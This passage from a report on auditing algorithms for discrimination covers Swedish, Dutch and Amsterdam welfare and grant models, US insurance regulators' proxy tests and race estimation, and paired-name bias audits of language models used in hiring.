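The model was largely ineffective at catching anyone, not just the men and rich people mentioned in later coverage. The agency has estimated from a random sample that 20 percent of applications contain a mistake. At that rate, almost 200,000 applications would have contained one in 2017. The model selected only 5,082 applications, so it must have missed at least 97 percent of those with mistakes.

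#### The agency's own test of fairness

The agency had designed a procedure for checking equal treatment but would not release any results. The journalists therefore ran the 2017 data through it themselves. It has two numerical steps:

1. Compare each group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. The group fails if its share has doubled, halved or changed by more than 30 percentage points.
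2. If a group fails, compare its share of the people selected with its share of the mistakes found among them. The group fails again if these differ by more than 10 points.

If a group fails both, the agency's lawyers decide whether it can use the model anyway.

Only education failed the first step, because the share of people with degrees had halved, and every group passed the second. Men made up 44 percent of the random sample. If the model selected women 1.5 times as often as men, men's share of those selected would be about 34 percent, far above the 22 percent at which they would fail. Lighthouse Reports points out that the model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass. This is partly because more women apply, but even per applicant, the model could select women about 2.8 times as often as men, which is still a very lenient limit.

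The second step is also lenient. Suppose women make up 70 percent of the people selected and 61 percent of the selected people who have mistakes. The nine-point difference passes, even though selected men are 1.5 times as likely as selected women to have mistakes.

#### The agency's reply and the end of the model

The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that wrongly selecting some groups more often did not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always made the final decision. But being investigated is itself a burden. Asked why it had nevertheless designed an equal-treatment procedure for selecting people to investigate, the agency said only that this was "appropriate".

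Sweden's data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025. The agency stopped using the model during the inspection, and the authority closed the case in November, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The authority closed it on the grounds that any risks had ended with the model's use, and did not rule on whether the model had broken the law. The agency said it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI rules. It had no plans to bring the model back, partly because it now received absence data directly from employers.

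The Swedish audit measured disparity better than the Rotterdam audit did, because it could compare who was selected with who had made mistakes. But it could not address either kind of influence, because the agency never disclosed the model's inputs. The journalists could not tell whether sex was one of them. The dataset also came in five versions, each with a different characteristic, that could not be merged, so the journalists could not test a profile combining characteristics, such as Rotterdam's migrant mother.

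### Student grants: a known rule and an unrecorded group

From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch education agency, DUO, used a simple table of points to check student grants. Students living away from their parents received a larger sum, and the agency wanted to find those who were really still at home. The rule used the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. It has no hidden calculation, so anyone with the table can work out a score:

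Score = education factor × (points for age and distance + a small adjustment for registration history)

A student aged 23 or 24 who lived between 2 and 5 kilometres from their parents got 55 points. This was multiplied by 1.0 for higher professional education, which left the score at 55, by 0.8 for university, which lowered it to 44, or by 1.1 for the upper levels of vocational education, which raised it to 61. Scores of 60 or more counted as high risk, so two students who differed only in their type of education could be classified differently.

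Migration background was not an input, and the agency did not record it. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an auditor could still find the affected groups by using clustering, which sorts people with similar characteristics into groups that the auditor does not have to define in advance. Auditors elsewhere sometimes estimate a person's race from their name and address instead.

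#### How the clustering tool works

The auditor first chooses a measure of unfavourable treatment, in this case whether the rule classed a student as high risk. The tool then works as follows:

1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Find the cluster in which treatment varies most.
3. Split it in two by grouping students who share the most categories, such as the same type of education and age band.
4. Keep the split if at least one new cluster is treated as badly as the old one or worse, and neither is too small.
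5. Repeat until no further split is possible.

A search for badly treated groups will always find some, even in random data, because some clusters look worse than others by chance. Holstege and colleagues therefore built the clusters from 80 percent of the students and tested the differences on the remaining 20 percent. They also required stronger evidence when testing several clusters. In simulations, the two precautions together prevented false alarms.

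They applied the tool to 214,599 students from 2014 and 38,976 from 2019, leaving out those whose distance from their parents was unknown. For 2014 it produced three clusters. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied the percentage of students with a non-European migration background for every combination of education, age and distance. The researchers used these figures to estimate the percentage in each cluster.

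| Cluster in 2014 | Students | Classed as high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The 2019 data produced two clusters. In the first, the rule classed 46 percent of people as high risk, and an estimated 36 percent had a non-European background. In the second, it classed 17 percent as high risk, and an estimated 14 percent had a non-European background.

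#### What the clusters add

The last two columns match closely, but the tool produced only the first of them. It grouped students by the same three characteristics that the rule used to score them, so it was bound to find that vocational students living near their parents had high scores. An auditor could read this from the table of points. The tool would have produced the same clusters even if migration background had been spread evenly across all students.

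Clustering the example lender's applicants by neighbourhood score and income would likewise separate those it rejects from those it approves, whether or not either input was related to a protected group. The link to a protected group has to come from other data, which in the Dutch case came from Statistics Netherlands.

The comparison was also not blind, because Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation where several of the researchers worked, had already used the national statistics to establish that the rule disadvantaged students with a non-European background. The Dutch government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. Holstege and colleagues accept that the tool cannot establish prohibited discrimination by itself and offer it as a starting point for experts. It would probably be more useful for a system with dozens of inputs, where nobody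 can easily see which people the system treats worst.

The cluster figures allow a rough estimate of the disparity. If students in the same cluster had the same chance of a high-risk label regardless of background, the rule would have labelled about 28 percent of students with a non-European background as high risk, and 18 percent of the others. The real gap may differ, because scores and backgrounds vary within each cluster.

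The national statistics also suggest how the gap arose. Students in vocational education and those living within 10 kilometres of their parents were more likely to have a non-European background, and the rule gave both groups more points. Age probably narrowed the gap, because students of 23 and over were also more likely to have a non-European background but generally received fewer points. Removing age from the rule because it correlates with background might therefore have widened the gap.

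The access in this case was the reverse of Sweden's. Migration background was not in the formula, so its direct influence was zero and any disparity had to come through the three inputs. Neither conclusion required the clustering tool. The evidence still leaves open whether any disparity was justified. Under EU law, an authority can defend indirect discrimination if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The agency had manually reviewed only 3,179 cases, so the researchers could not test how well the points identified students not entitled to the grant.

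### Amsterdam: full cooperation

Amsterdam wanted to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and flagged those that needed investigation. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in 2023, the city complied immediately. Data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for eight characteristics, including sex, nationality and parenthood.

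Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and previous benefit applications. The city left out sex, age and nationality, as well as postcodes, because postcodes could act as proxies. The model was additive, like those Tan and colleagues used for COMPAS, so staff could see how much each input contributed to a score. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations.

#### The first results

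The city tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Since the model did not receive sex or nationality, these differences had to come through its 15 inputs.

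The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which authorities rarely do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction from the model, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

How large the model's bias looks depends on the measure. These are the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
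|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. But the third row gives the relevant figures for a person whose application was in order, and their ratio is 1.7. The city's measure makes the gap look smaller because it divides the number of wrongly flagged applicants by everyone in the group. The figures imply that reviewers considered 60 percent of non-Dutch applications worth investigating and 47 percent of Dutch ones, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. If reviewers were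 too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, the measure would hide part of that bias.

#### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not needed investigation, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and the need for investigation in the training data, which made inputs that acted as proxies for nationality less useful to the model as predictors.

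On the same test applications, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Among people whom the model flagged, however, the difference between groups in how often it was wrong increased substantially. Parents, whom the city had not checked, had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap also widened.

Lighthouse Reports overstates such trade-offs when it describes them as mathematically guaranteed and says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The limit that emerged in the dispute over COMPAS rules out equality on every measure at once, but a model that is unequal on several measures can still improve on more than one, particularly if it becomes more accurate.

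#### The pilot and the decision to stop

From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias reversed, and Smart Check now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city had hoped for fewer investigations and a higher share that found something, but investigations increased and that share barely changed.

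Reweighting alone does not explain the result, because the same reweighted model had looked balanced by nationality on the earlier applications. Something else must have changed, such as the mix of applicants or how reviewers judged them. The city admitted that deciding which applications were "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation.

Chance may also have played a part. If the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged a fifth of each on average, a difference of 22 percent would be about the largest that chance alone was likely to produce. The real numbers may have provided stronger evidence, but a pilot of this size could not measure modest gaps precisely. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He wanted about another year of testing.

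In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a review by the consulting firm Deloitte. Its advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked it to abandon the pilot in March 2022, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

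When the city stopped the pilot, the work went back to caseworkers whom it had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". His objection is fair, since the city never tried to correct the caseworkers' bias as systematically. But the city had little reason to keep Smart Check, because the pilot had not shown that it was fairer than the caseworkers or better at finding errors.

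Because Amsterdam cooperated, the journalists could answer more questions than in the other cases. They could use the list of inputs to rule out direct influence, and they could measure disparity against reviewers' judgements. They could also conclude that information about nationality reached the scores indirectly, but they could not identify which inputs carried it without individual records that combined nationality with the 15 inputs. They also had to trust the city's totals. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, although the journalists found no sign that it had altered any figures.

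### What EU law allows

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An agency can therefore usually compare men and women but may be unable to compare ethnic groups.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, originally made an exception that let providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning the organisations that develop them, process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

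The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and strong privacy measures such as pseudonyms protect them.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
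- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The ban on access by other parties matters most to outside auditors. Article 4a would let a city test its own model for ethnic bias, but it gives the city no basis for sharing ethnicity records with journalists or researchers. Amsterdam's approach of running the tests itself and releasing only totals fits the rule much better. The first condition could also affect cases like the student grants, because an agency that can get adequate group totals from a statistics office may struggle to show that it needs data on individuals.

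Article 4a permits testing but does not itself require it. For organisations that use high-risk systems, and for all other AI systems, it explicitly creates no duty to look for bias. Other parts of the Act will require providers of high-risk systems to do so, but these do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include deciding on access to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

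Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply even without such changes, but their providers and users have until 2 August 2030.

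## Insurance pricing: regulators' tests for proxies

American insurance regulators can order companies to test their own models, unlike the outsiders who audited Europe's benefit systems. Insurers aim to charge people according to their expected claims, so a regulator has to separate intended price differences based on risk from those that come from a protected attribute.

Colorado has gone furthest in writing such a test. A 2021 state law bans insurers from using outside data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or several other attributes (Colorado General Assembly, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data*, 2021). In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft rule, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, that would have required life insurers to run a yearly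 statistical test for such discrimination.

### Colorado's draft procedure

The draft separates traditional inputs, such as medical history, driving records and the income an applicant reports, from external ones, such as credit scores, purchasing habits, home ownership and education. Only external inputs can fail the last step of the test:

1. Estimate each applicant's race from their name and address.
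2. Fit a regression that predicts approval from estimated race. The insurer may also include policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. Stop if no minority group's approval rate differs from that of white applicants by a statistically significant amount, or if the difference is under 5 percentage points.
4. Otherwise fit two more regressions, one with all the insurer's inputs and one with the same inputs plus estimated race.
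5. Compare each external input's coefficient, meaning its weight, in the two regressions. If an input's coefficient differs at all, the insurer must treat that input as unfairly discriminatory and correct the problem.

Premiums go through the same steps, with a trigger of 5 percent above the average premium.

The last step assumes that if an input predicts an outcome only because it carries information about race, it should lose its weight once race is in the regression. The US Federal Trade Commission used this test in 2007 to study credit-based insurance scores, according to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026).

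### What makes a coefficient shift

The example lender had no record of who repaid. Suppose it now has one, and repayment equals I + A + noise. Members of group +1 repay better than members of group −1 with the same income, perhaps because they lose their jobs less often, and the neighbourhood makes no difference. The best-fitting formula without A is 0.77N + 1.11I. With A included, it is I + A. The coefficient on N falls from 0.77 to zero, so the test flags N. The size of the shift follows a general rule:

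Shift on N = (coefficient on A in the second regression) × (rise in A per unit of N among people with the same income)

Here that is 1 × 0.77. The shift shows that N predicted repayment only by standing in for group.

However, Colorado's draft applies the comparison to the insurer's own approvals and premiums rather than to claims, the equivalent of repayment, and this changes the result.

| Outcome in the regression | Coefficient on N without A | Coefficient on N with A | Shift |
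|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Example lender's score, 2N + I | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second lender's score, 2N + I − 1.9A | 0.53 | 2 | −1.47 |

The example lender's approval rates differ by 78 percentage points, so it goes directly to the last step. It passes that step if the regression uses its scores, because N and I already explain the scores perfectly and A gets no weight. The regulator then cannot attribute the gap to any input. The second lender approves both groups at the same rate, so the test stops at step 3 and does not detect its shift.

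With real data, the draft is instead too strict. Estimated coefficients almost never match exactly, so nearly every external input would fail a test for "any difference". The draft also prescribes logistic regression for approvals, where coefficients can shift even for an input unrelated to race. Suppose an input X and the attribute A are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the log-odds of approval equal X + A. Leaving A out lowers the coefficient on X from 1 to 0.80.

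The statute is less strict than the draft. It defines unfair discrimination as a disproportionately negative outcome that exceeds a reasonable correlation with losses and costs. Comparing coefficients on claims would come closer to that definition, because it could show whether an input predicts losses for any reason other than race.

Even then, the comparison would miss some proxies. The input W, which was +1 or −1 in one group and 0 in the other, has a coefficient of zero whether or not the regression includes A. So do the two coin flips that reveal group only when multiplied. A coefficient can also shift because both regressions omit some other input, as in the COMPAS surrogates.

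### The rules in force

Colorado has not adopted the draft. In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, presented an alternative that allows more choice of outcomes, controls and ways of estimating race. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026), the council's regression also controls for the model's output. The example lender would pass such a test of its approvals, since two applicants with the same score always get the same decision. Controlling for the score removes the disparity that the score itself creates, which most people would want the test to find.

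A separate Colorado rule on how insurers govern their models has covered life insurers since 2023 and car and health insurers since 15 October 2025, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). The rule requires insurers to describe in their annual reports how they test for unfair discrimination, but a state bulletin waives this requirement. Colorado reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026, and the waiver lasts until the state adopts testing standards, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

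New York leaves the choice of method to insurers. Its Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024, with a three-step assessment that Alston & Bird (2024) describes as mandatory:

1. The insurer checks whether its model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group or on similarly situated customers.
2. If it does, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and changes the model if there is none.
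3. If there is one, the insurer still has to search for a less discriminatory input or method that would meet its business needs.

Hinshaw's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence and External* (2024) describes New York's letter as guidance, but says it signals the state's enforcement priorities. Insurers do not have to collect extra data on race and may infer race using accepted statistical methods.

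One of New York's suggested measures is the adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by the other's. For the example lender it is 11/89, or about 0.12. Huang and Hooker point out that the state does not specify whether insurers should calculate such measures before or after adjusting for risk. An insurer can therefore choose the version that makes the gap between groups look smaller.

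Other states are still writing their rules. Rodriguez's *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (4 December 2026) reports that the state's proposal would also require insurers to have ways to halt unauthorised AI actions. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together state regulators, is expanding a pilot programme for evaluating insurers' AI.

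Colorado has a general law on automated decisions, separate from its insurance rules. The law's draft regulations keep a start date of 1 January 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final text appears.

### Testing prices that contain no chance

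Statistical significance depends on the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary between samples. The usual formula treats whatever the regression fails to explain as random noise. A pricing algorithm has no such noise, because it gives the same customer the same quote every time. The unexplained part comes from features of the algorithm that a simple regression cannot capture, such as surcharges for certain territories, and these may be concentrated where minorities live. Huang and Hooker show that the usual standard errors can then be too large or too small, and recommend a formula that accounts for this pattern.

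The method was tested on quotes that ProPublica had collected from 34 car insurers in Illinois. Every quote was for the same driver, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and no accidents, so only the ZIP code varied. In 104 of the 923 ZIP codes, at least half the population was non-white. The corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones.

#### Conditional parity

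Huang and Hooker read the first part of Colorado's draft as a test of conditional demographic parity, which requires people with the same legitimate risk factors to face the same prices, whatever their group. Their regression tests a weaker version that requires only equal average prices.

Under Colorado's draft, an insurer can stop testing when a gap is not statistically significant, which favors insurers with few customers. If an insurer approves 60 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants, the 10-point gap is twice the limit but not significant, so the insurer need not test further. Huang and Hooker would also reverse the burden of proof, passing an insurer only if the whole confidence interval lay within the tolerance. In this example the 90 percent interval runs from about −1.5 to 21.5 points, so their verdict would be "insufficient information".

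After controlling for average claims costs and for location in Chicago, they found that all 34 insurers charged more in minority ZIP codes, by $34 to $158 a year. To pass, an insurer had to keep the gap below 5 percent of the average premium, or $18.51, and keep the ratio of the two groups' prices between 0.80 and 1.25. None passed, but that result depends heavily on the first limit. Half would have passed on the ratio condition alone, since the whole interval lay within the ratio limits for 17 insurers.

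A failure shows only that the controls did not explain the gap, not that race set the price. The claims figures were state averages for 2012 to 2014, while the quotes were from 2017, and an insurer's own losses may follow a different pattern. The insurance industry raised a similar objection to ProPublica's original analysis. Huang and Hooker accept these limits and present the results as an illustration of the method.

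#### Proxy discrimination

For their second criterion, proxy discrimination, Huang and Hooker compared each insurer's coefficient on claims costs with and without an indicator for minority ZIP codes. When the two regressions were treated as independent, none of the 34 changes in the coefficient was significant. But both regressions use the same prices, so their coefficients rise and fall together, and the difference between them varies much less than it would if they were independent. The corrected standard errors were 92 percent smaller on average, and all 34 changes became significant. Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 insurers whose change also exceeded 10 percent of the original coefficient, the minimum they had chosen.

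The flags are weaker evidence of proxies than they appear. The outcome is again the insurer's own price, so the shift equals the insurer's extra charge for minority ZIP codes multiplied by the link between minority status and claims costs. In the published figures, that link is about 0.092 for every insurer, because they all quoted for the same places. The shift is therefore just the conditional parity result scaled down.

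Expressing the shift as a percentage of the original coefficient penalises insurers that rely less on the suspected proxy. The test flagged USAA Casualty, which charged only $35 more in minority ZIP codes, for a shift of 11.5 percent, but not Metropolitan Group, which charged $120 more and had a shift of 9.3 percent. When claims costs rise by 10 percent, premiums rise by roughly 0.7 percent at USAA Casualty and 2.7 percent at Metropolitan Group, so the same absolute shift is nearly four times as large in percentage terms at USAA Casualty.

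### Guessing race from names and addresses

American lenders generally may not record applicants' race except for mortgages, and insurers rarely have it. Regulators and companies therefore estimate it, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each racial group, the method multiplies two numbers from census data: the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to the group, and the share of the whole group that lives in the applicant's area. It then scales the results to add up to 1.

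Suppose 70 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 30 percent are white, and the applicant's area is home to 1 in 10,000 Black Americans and 4 in 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for Black and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for white, so the applicant has a 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.2) = 37 percent chance of being Black. An auditor who assigns everyone to their most likely group would record this applicant as white. Colorado's draft uses a version of this method that also includes first names.

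The method assumes that, within a racial group, people's names don't help predict where they live. This assumption fails when relatives share a surname and live near each other. In 2013 federal agencies relied on race estimated this way in a case against the car lender Ally, which had to pay $80 million. Republican staff in Congress later called the technique junk science.

#### How guesses shrink or inflate a gap

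Random labelling errors mix the groups, which makes the disparity between them look smaller. If an auditor of the example lender mislabelled 9 percent of each group at random, the auditor would measure a disparity of 3.1 instead of 3.8.

Guessing applicants' groups from their addresses produces systematic errors. An auditor who labels applicants by the sign of N is also wrong about 9 percent of the time, but the errors fall on people whose neighbourhood scores resemble the other group's. Because those scores also determine the lender's decisions, the auditor measures a disparity of 3.9. With the same labels, the auditor would measure a disparity of 0.4 for a lender that scored applicants by N − 0.8A, even though that lender's true disparity would be zero.

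Guessed labels also distort the coefficient comparison. In the repayment example, adding the guessed label instead of A lowers the coefficient on N only from 0.77 to 0.37, so N would seem to predict repayment partly for reasons unrelated to group.

#### Evidence from North Carolina

Xin and colleagues measured these effects with records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. They estimated each voter's race from name and ZIP code, and assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and gender. The race estimates were right for 81 percent of voters overall but for only 65 percent of Black voters, nearly a third of whom were classified as white.

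The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters, without controls. For the middle column, the researchers assigned each person the average premium for their reported race, which isolates the effect of mixing the groups.

| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

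Mixing alone shrank every gap, but with actual premiums, estimated race still understated the gaps for Hispanic and Asian voters and overstated the gap for Black voters by 29 percent. The overstatement was 31 percent after controlling for age, gender and neighbourhood income, poverty and unemployment. With these controls, the gaps for Hispanic and Asian voters were almost the same using estimated or actual race, so the adjusted regressions provide stronger evidence of overstatement than of understatement.

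The size of the effect may not carry over to real insurers. Premiums in the study varied only with ZIP code, age and gender, so the address used to assign the racial label also largely determined the price. Real prices also depend on driving records and credit. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such audits as a diagnostic tool, and suggest that a trusted third party could hold real data on race and run the tests without showing insurers the data.

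### How strong a proxy is too strong

A company that screens inputs before building a model needs to decide how much information about race an input may carry. Sharma's test, published in November 2026, looks for the range of an input's values with the highest share of one group, and it includes a way to set this limit. Sharma works for Upstart, which has a commercial interest in the method.

A fixed cut-off would treat groups unequally. If an input failed whenever some range of its values was 95 percent one group, a group that makes up half the population would reach the limit when those values were 19 times as common among its members as among others. For a group that makes up 3 percent of the population, they would have to be 614 times as common. Sharma therefore fixes this ratio, called the Bayes factor B, and calculates the cut-off for each group from its population share π:

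Cut-off = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 19, the cut-off is 95 percent for a group that makes up half the population and 37 percent for one that makes up 3 percent.

For the example lender, 99.9 percent of the applicants in the top tenth by neighbourhood score belong to group +1, so N fails at any plausible threshold. In the top tenth by income, about 76 percent belong to group +1, which corresponds to B = 3.1, so income passes if the company sets the threshold at 19 and fails if it sets it at 3. Sharma used both thresholds, 19 in the simulations and 3 for California census data, where low schooling failed with a factor of 3.2.

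The width of the range also matters. Among the top 1 percent of incomes, the factor rises to 5.7. Using narrower ranges detects smaller concentrations but also flags more inputs by chance.

Sharma lets each company set the limit, and suggests using inputs that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. This would make screening consistent, but it would also build past judgements into the standard. If credit scores are strong proxies, the limit will be lenient. Compliance staff interviewed by other researchers said regulators had given them no concrete metrics.

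The cut-off is harder still to set when race is estimated. If a method gives members of a group a 90 percent chance of belonging to it and everyone else a 10 percent chance, a range that is 95 percent that group appears to be 86 percent. Sharma shows how to lower the cut-off to compensate, but the correction fails when the input being tested was also used to estimate race, so a company cannot use it to test ZIP codes if it estimated race from addresses.

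### Proxies and disparate impact in US law

The legal consequences of using a strong proxy depend on which theory of discrimination applies. Huang and Hooker present both of their criteria as tests for disparate impact. Sharma treats the use of proxies as disparate treatment, arguing that a lender who bases decisions on an input that reveals race is in effect basing them on race. The choice of theory matters more now that the federal government opposes disparate-impact liability.

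In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act rule now in court, in November 2025, it said that a lender could still break the law by intentionally designing or applying neutral criteria as proxies to favour or disfavour a group. A coefficient shift would not prove that intent, but a lender that saw the shift and kept the input might find its motives harder to defend.

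Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the act allows disparate-impact claims, and no agency can overturn that decision by issuing a rule.

Opponents of disparate-impact liability cite the text of the credit act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and does not mention effects. They also argue that the threat of liability pushes lenders to balance their results by race, which is disparate treatment. The second lender did this when it subtracted 1.9A to equalise the groups' average scores.

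Supporters reply that Congress knew of the effects test when it extended the credit act in the 1970s, and that regulators applied it for decades. They add that an automated model can reproduce a racial pattern without any prejudiced employee, and that outsiders can rarely prove what the developers of a hidden model intended. The doctrine also does not require equal results, because it allows the business-necessity defence. In the example, a lender could drop N and score on income alone, which would cut the disparity from 3.8 to 0.6 without using anyone's group. Whether the lender had to do so would depend on how much accuracy it lost.

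The states are the main regulators of insurance, and the credit act does not cover it, so Colorado's statute and New York's letter do not depend on the outcome of the federal case. Home insurance is a partial exception because federal housing officials have applied the Fair Housing Act to it, and insurers have contested this in court since 2013.

Insurers generally argue that a price is fair if it matches expected losses, and that charging equal prices for unequal risks would be unfair. On that view, N is a legitimate input whenever it predicts claims. Critics answer that using an input whose predictive power disappears once the regression includes race is a way of charging by race. The repayment example supports both positions, since N does predict repayment, but only because it is correlated with group. If job losses explain why the groups repay differently, a lender that recorded applicants'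 job histories could predict repayment without using N or race.

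## Language models that judge applicants and defendants

Pricing and credit-scoring models take a table as input, so an auditor can flip, shuffle or remove a column. A language model takes text, such as a résumé or a defendant's statement, and returns an answer such as a yes, a salary or a verdict. Information about the person's race or sex is in names, pronouns, clubs, colleges and turns of phrase rather than in a column, so the auditor has to decide which of these cues to change.

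Deleting names from résumés doesn't remedy discrimination any more than deleting race from an application form does. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research on nine models in which the wording of anonymised résumés still revealed demographic identity.

### A paired test on a language model

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the classic résumé experiments to 14 language models. Their procedure has five steps:

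1. Choose a real job posting and a fixed instruction. The model acts as a hiring manager and answers only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
2. Write a candidate profile with an education and a work history but no name.
3. Make two copies. Give one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.
4. Send each copy in a separate request, with the model set to return its most likely answer instead of a random one.
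5. Count the pairs in which the two answers differ, and compare how many favour each group.

Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Pairs with matching answers reveal nothing about direction, so the significance test uses only the others:

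(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

If names made no difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20.

The gap can be much smaller than the share of decisions that depend on the name. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent, but most of the differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of only 3 points. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) distinguishes such instability from directional bias, in which one group consistently loses. Comparing group averages misses the instability, but an applicant may still lose an interview because of a name. An auditor could measure how much of the instability is unrelated to race by swapping two names from the same group.

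### Why the wording matters

Flipping A changes every score from the second lender by 3.8 points, regardless of the applicant's neighbourhood and income. A language model has no fixed weight for a name, so the effect of changing the name can depend on every other word in the request, including the auditor's instructions.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with short hiring prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and other models treated Black and white applicants, and men and women, almost equally. The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, even though the instruction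 not to discriminate remained in the prompt. Every gap favoured Black applicants over white ones or women over men.

The instruction can also make a model rely more on the name. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries from the same full résumés under different instructions. In eight of ten comparisons, the estimated salary gap between men and women was larger when the models were told to judge "based on the name only" than when they were told to use the entire profile.

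Some apparent effects of wording come from mistakes in the audit. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, mostly about hiring, lending and emergency medicine. Rewording the hiring instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by about a third of a standard deviation, but the schedule for these requests had paired Black names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications under both sets of names, the effect almost disappeared.

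### What changes along with the name

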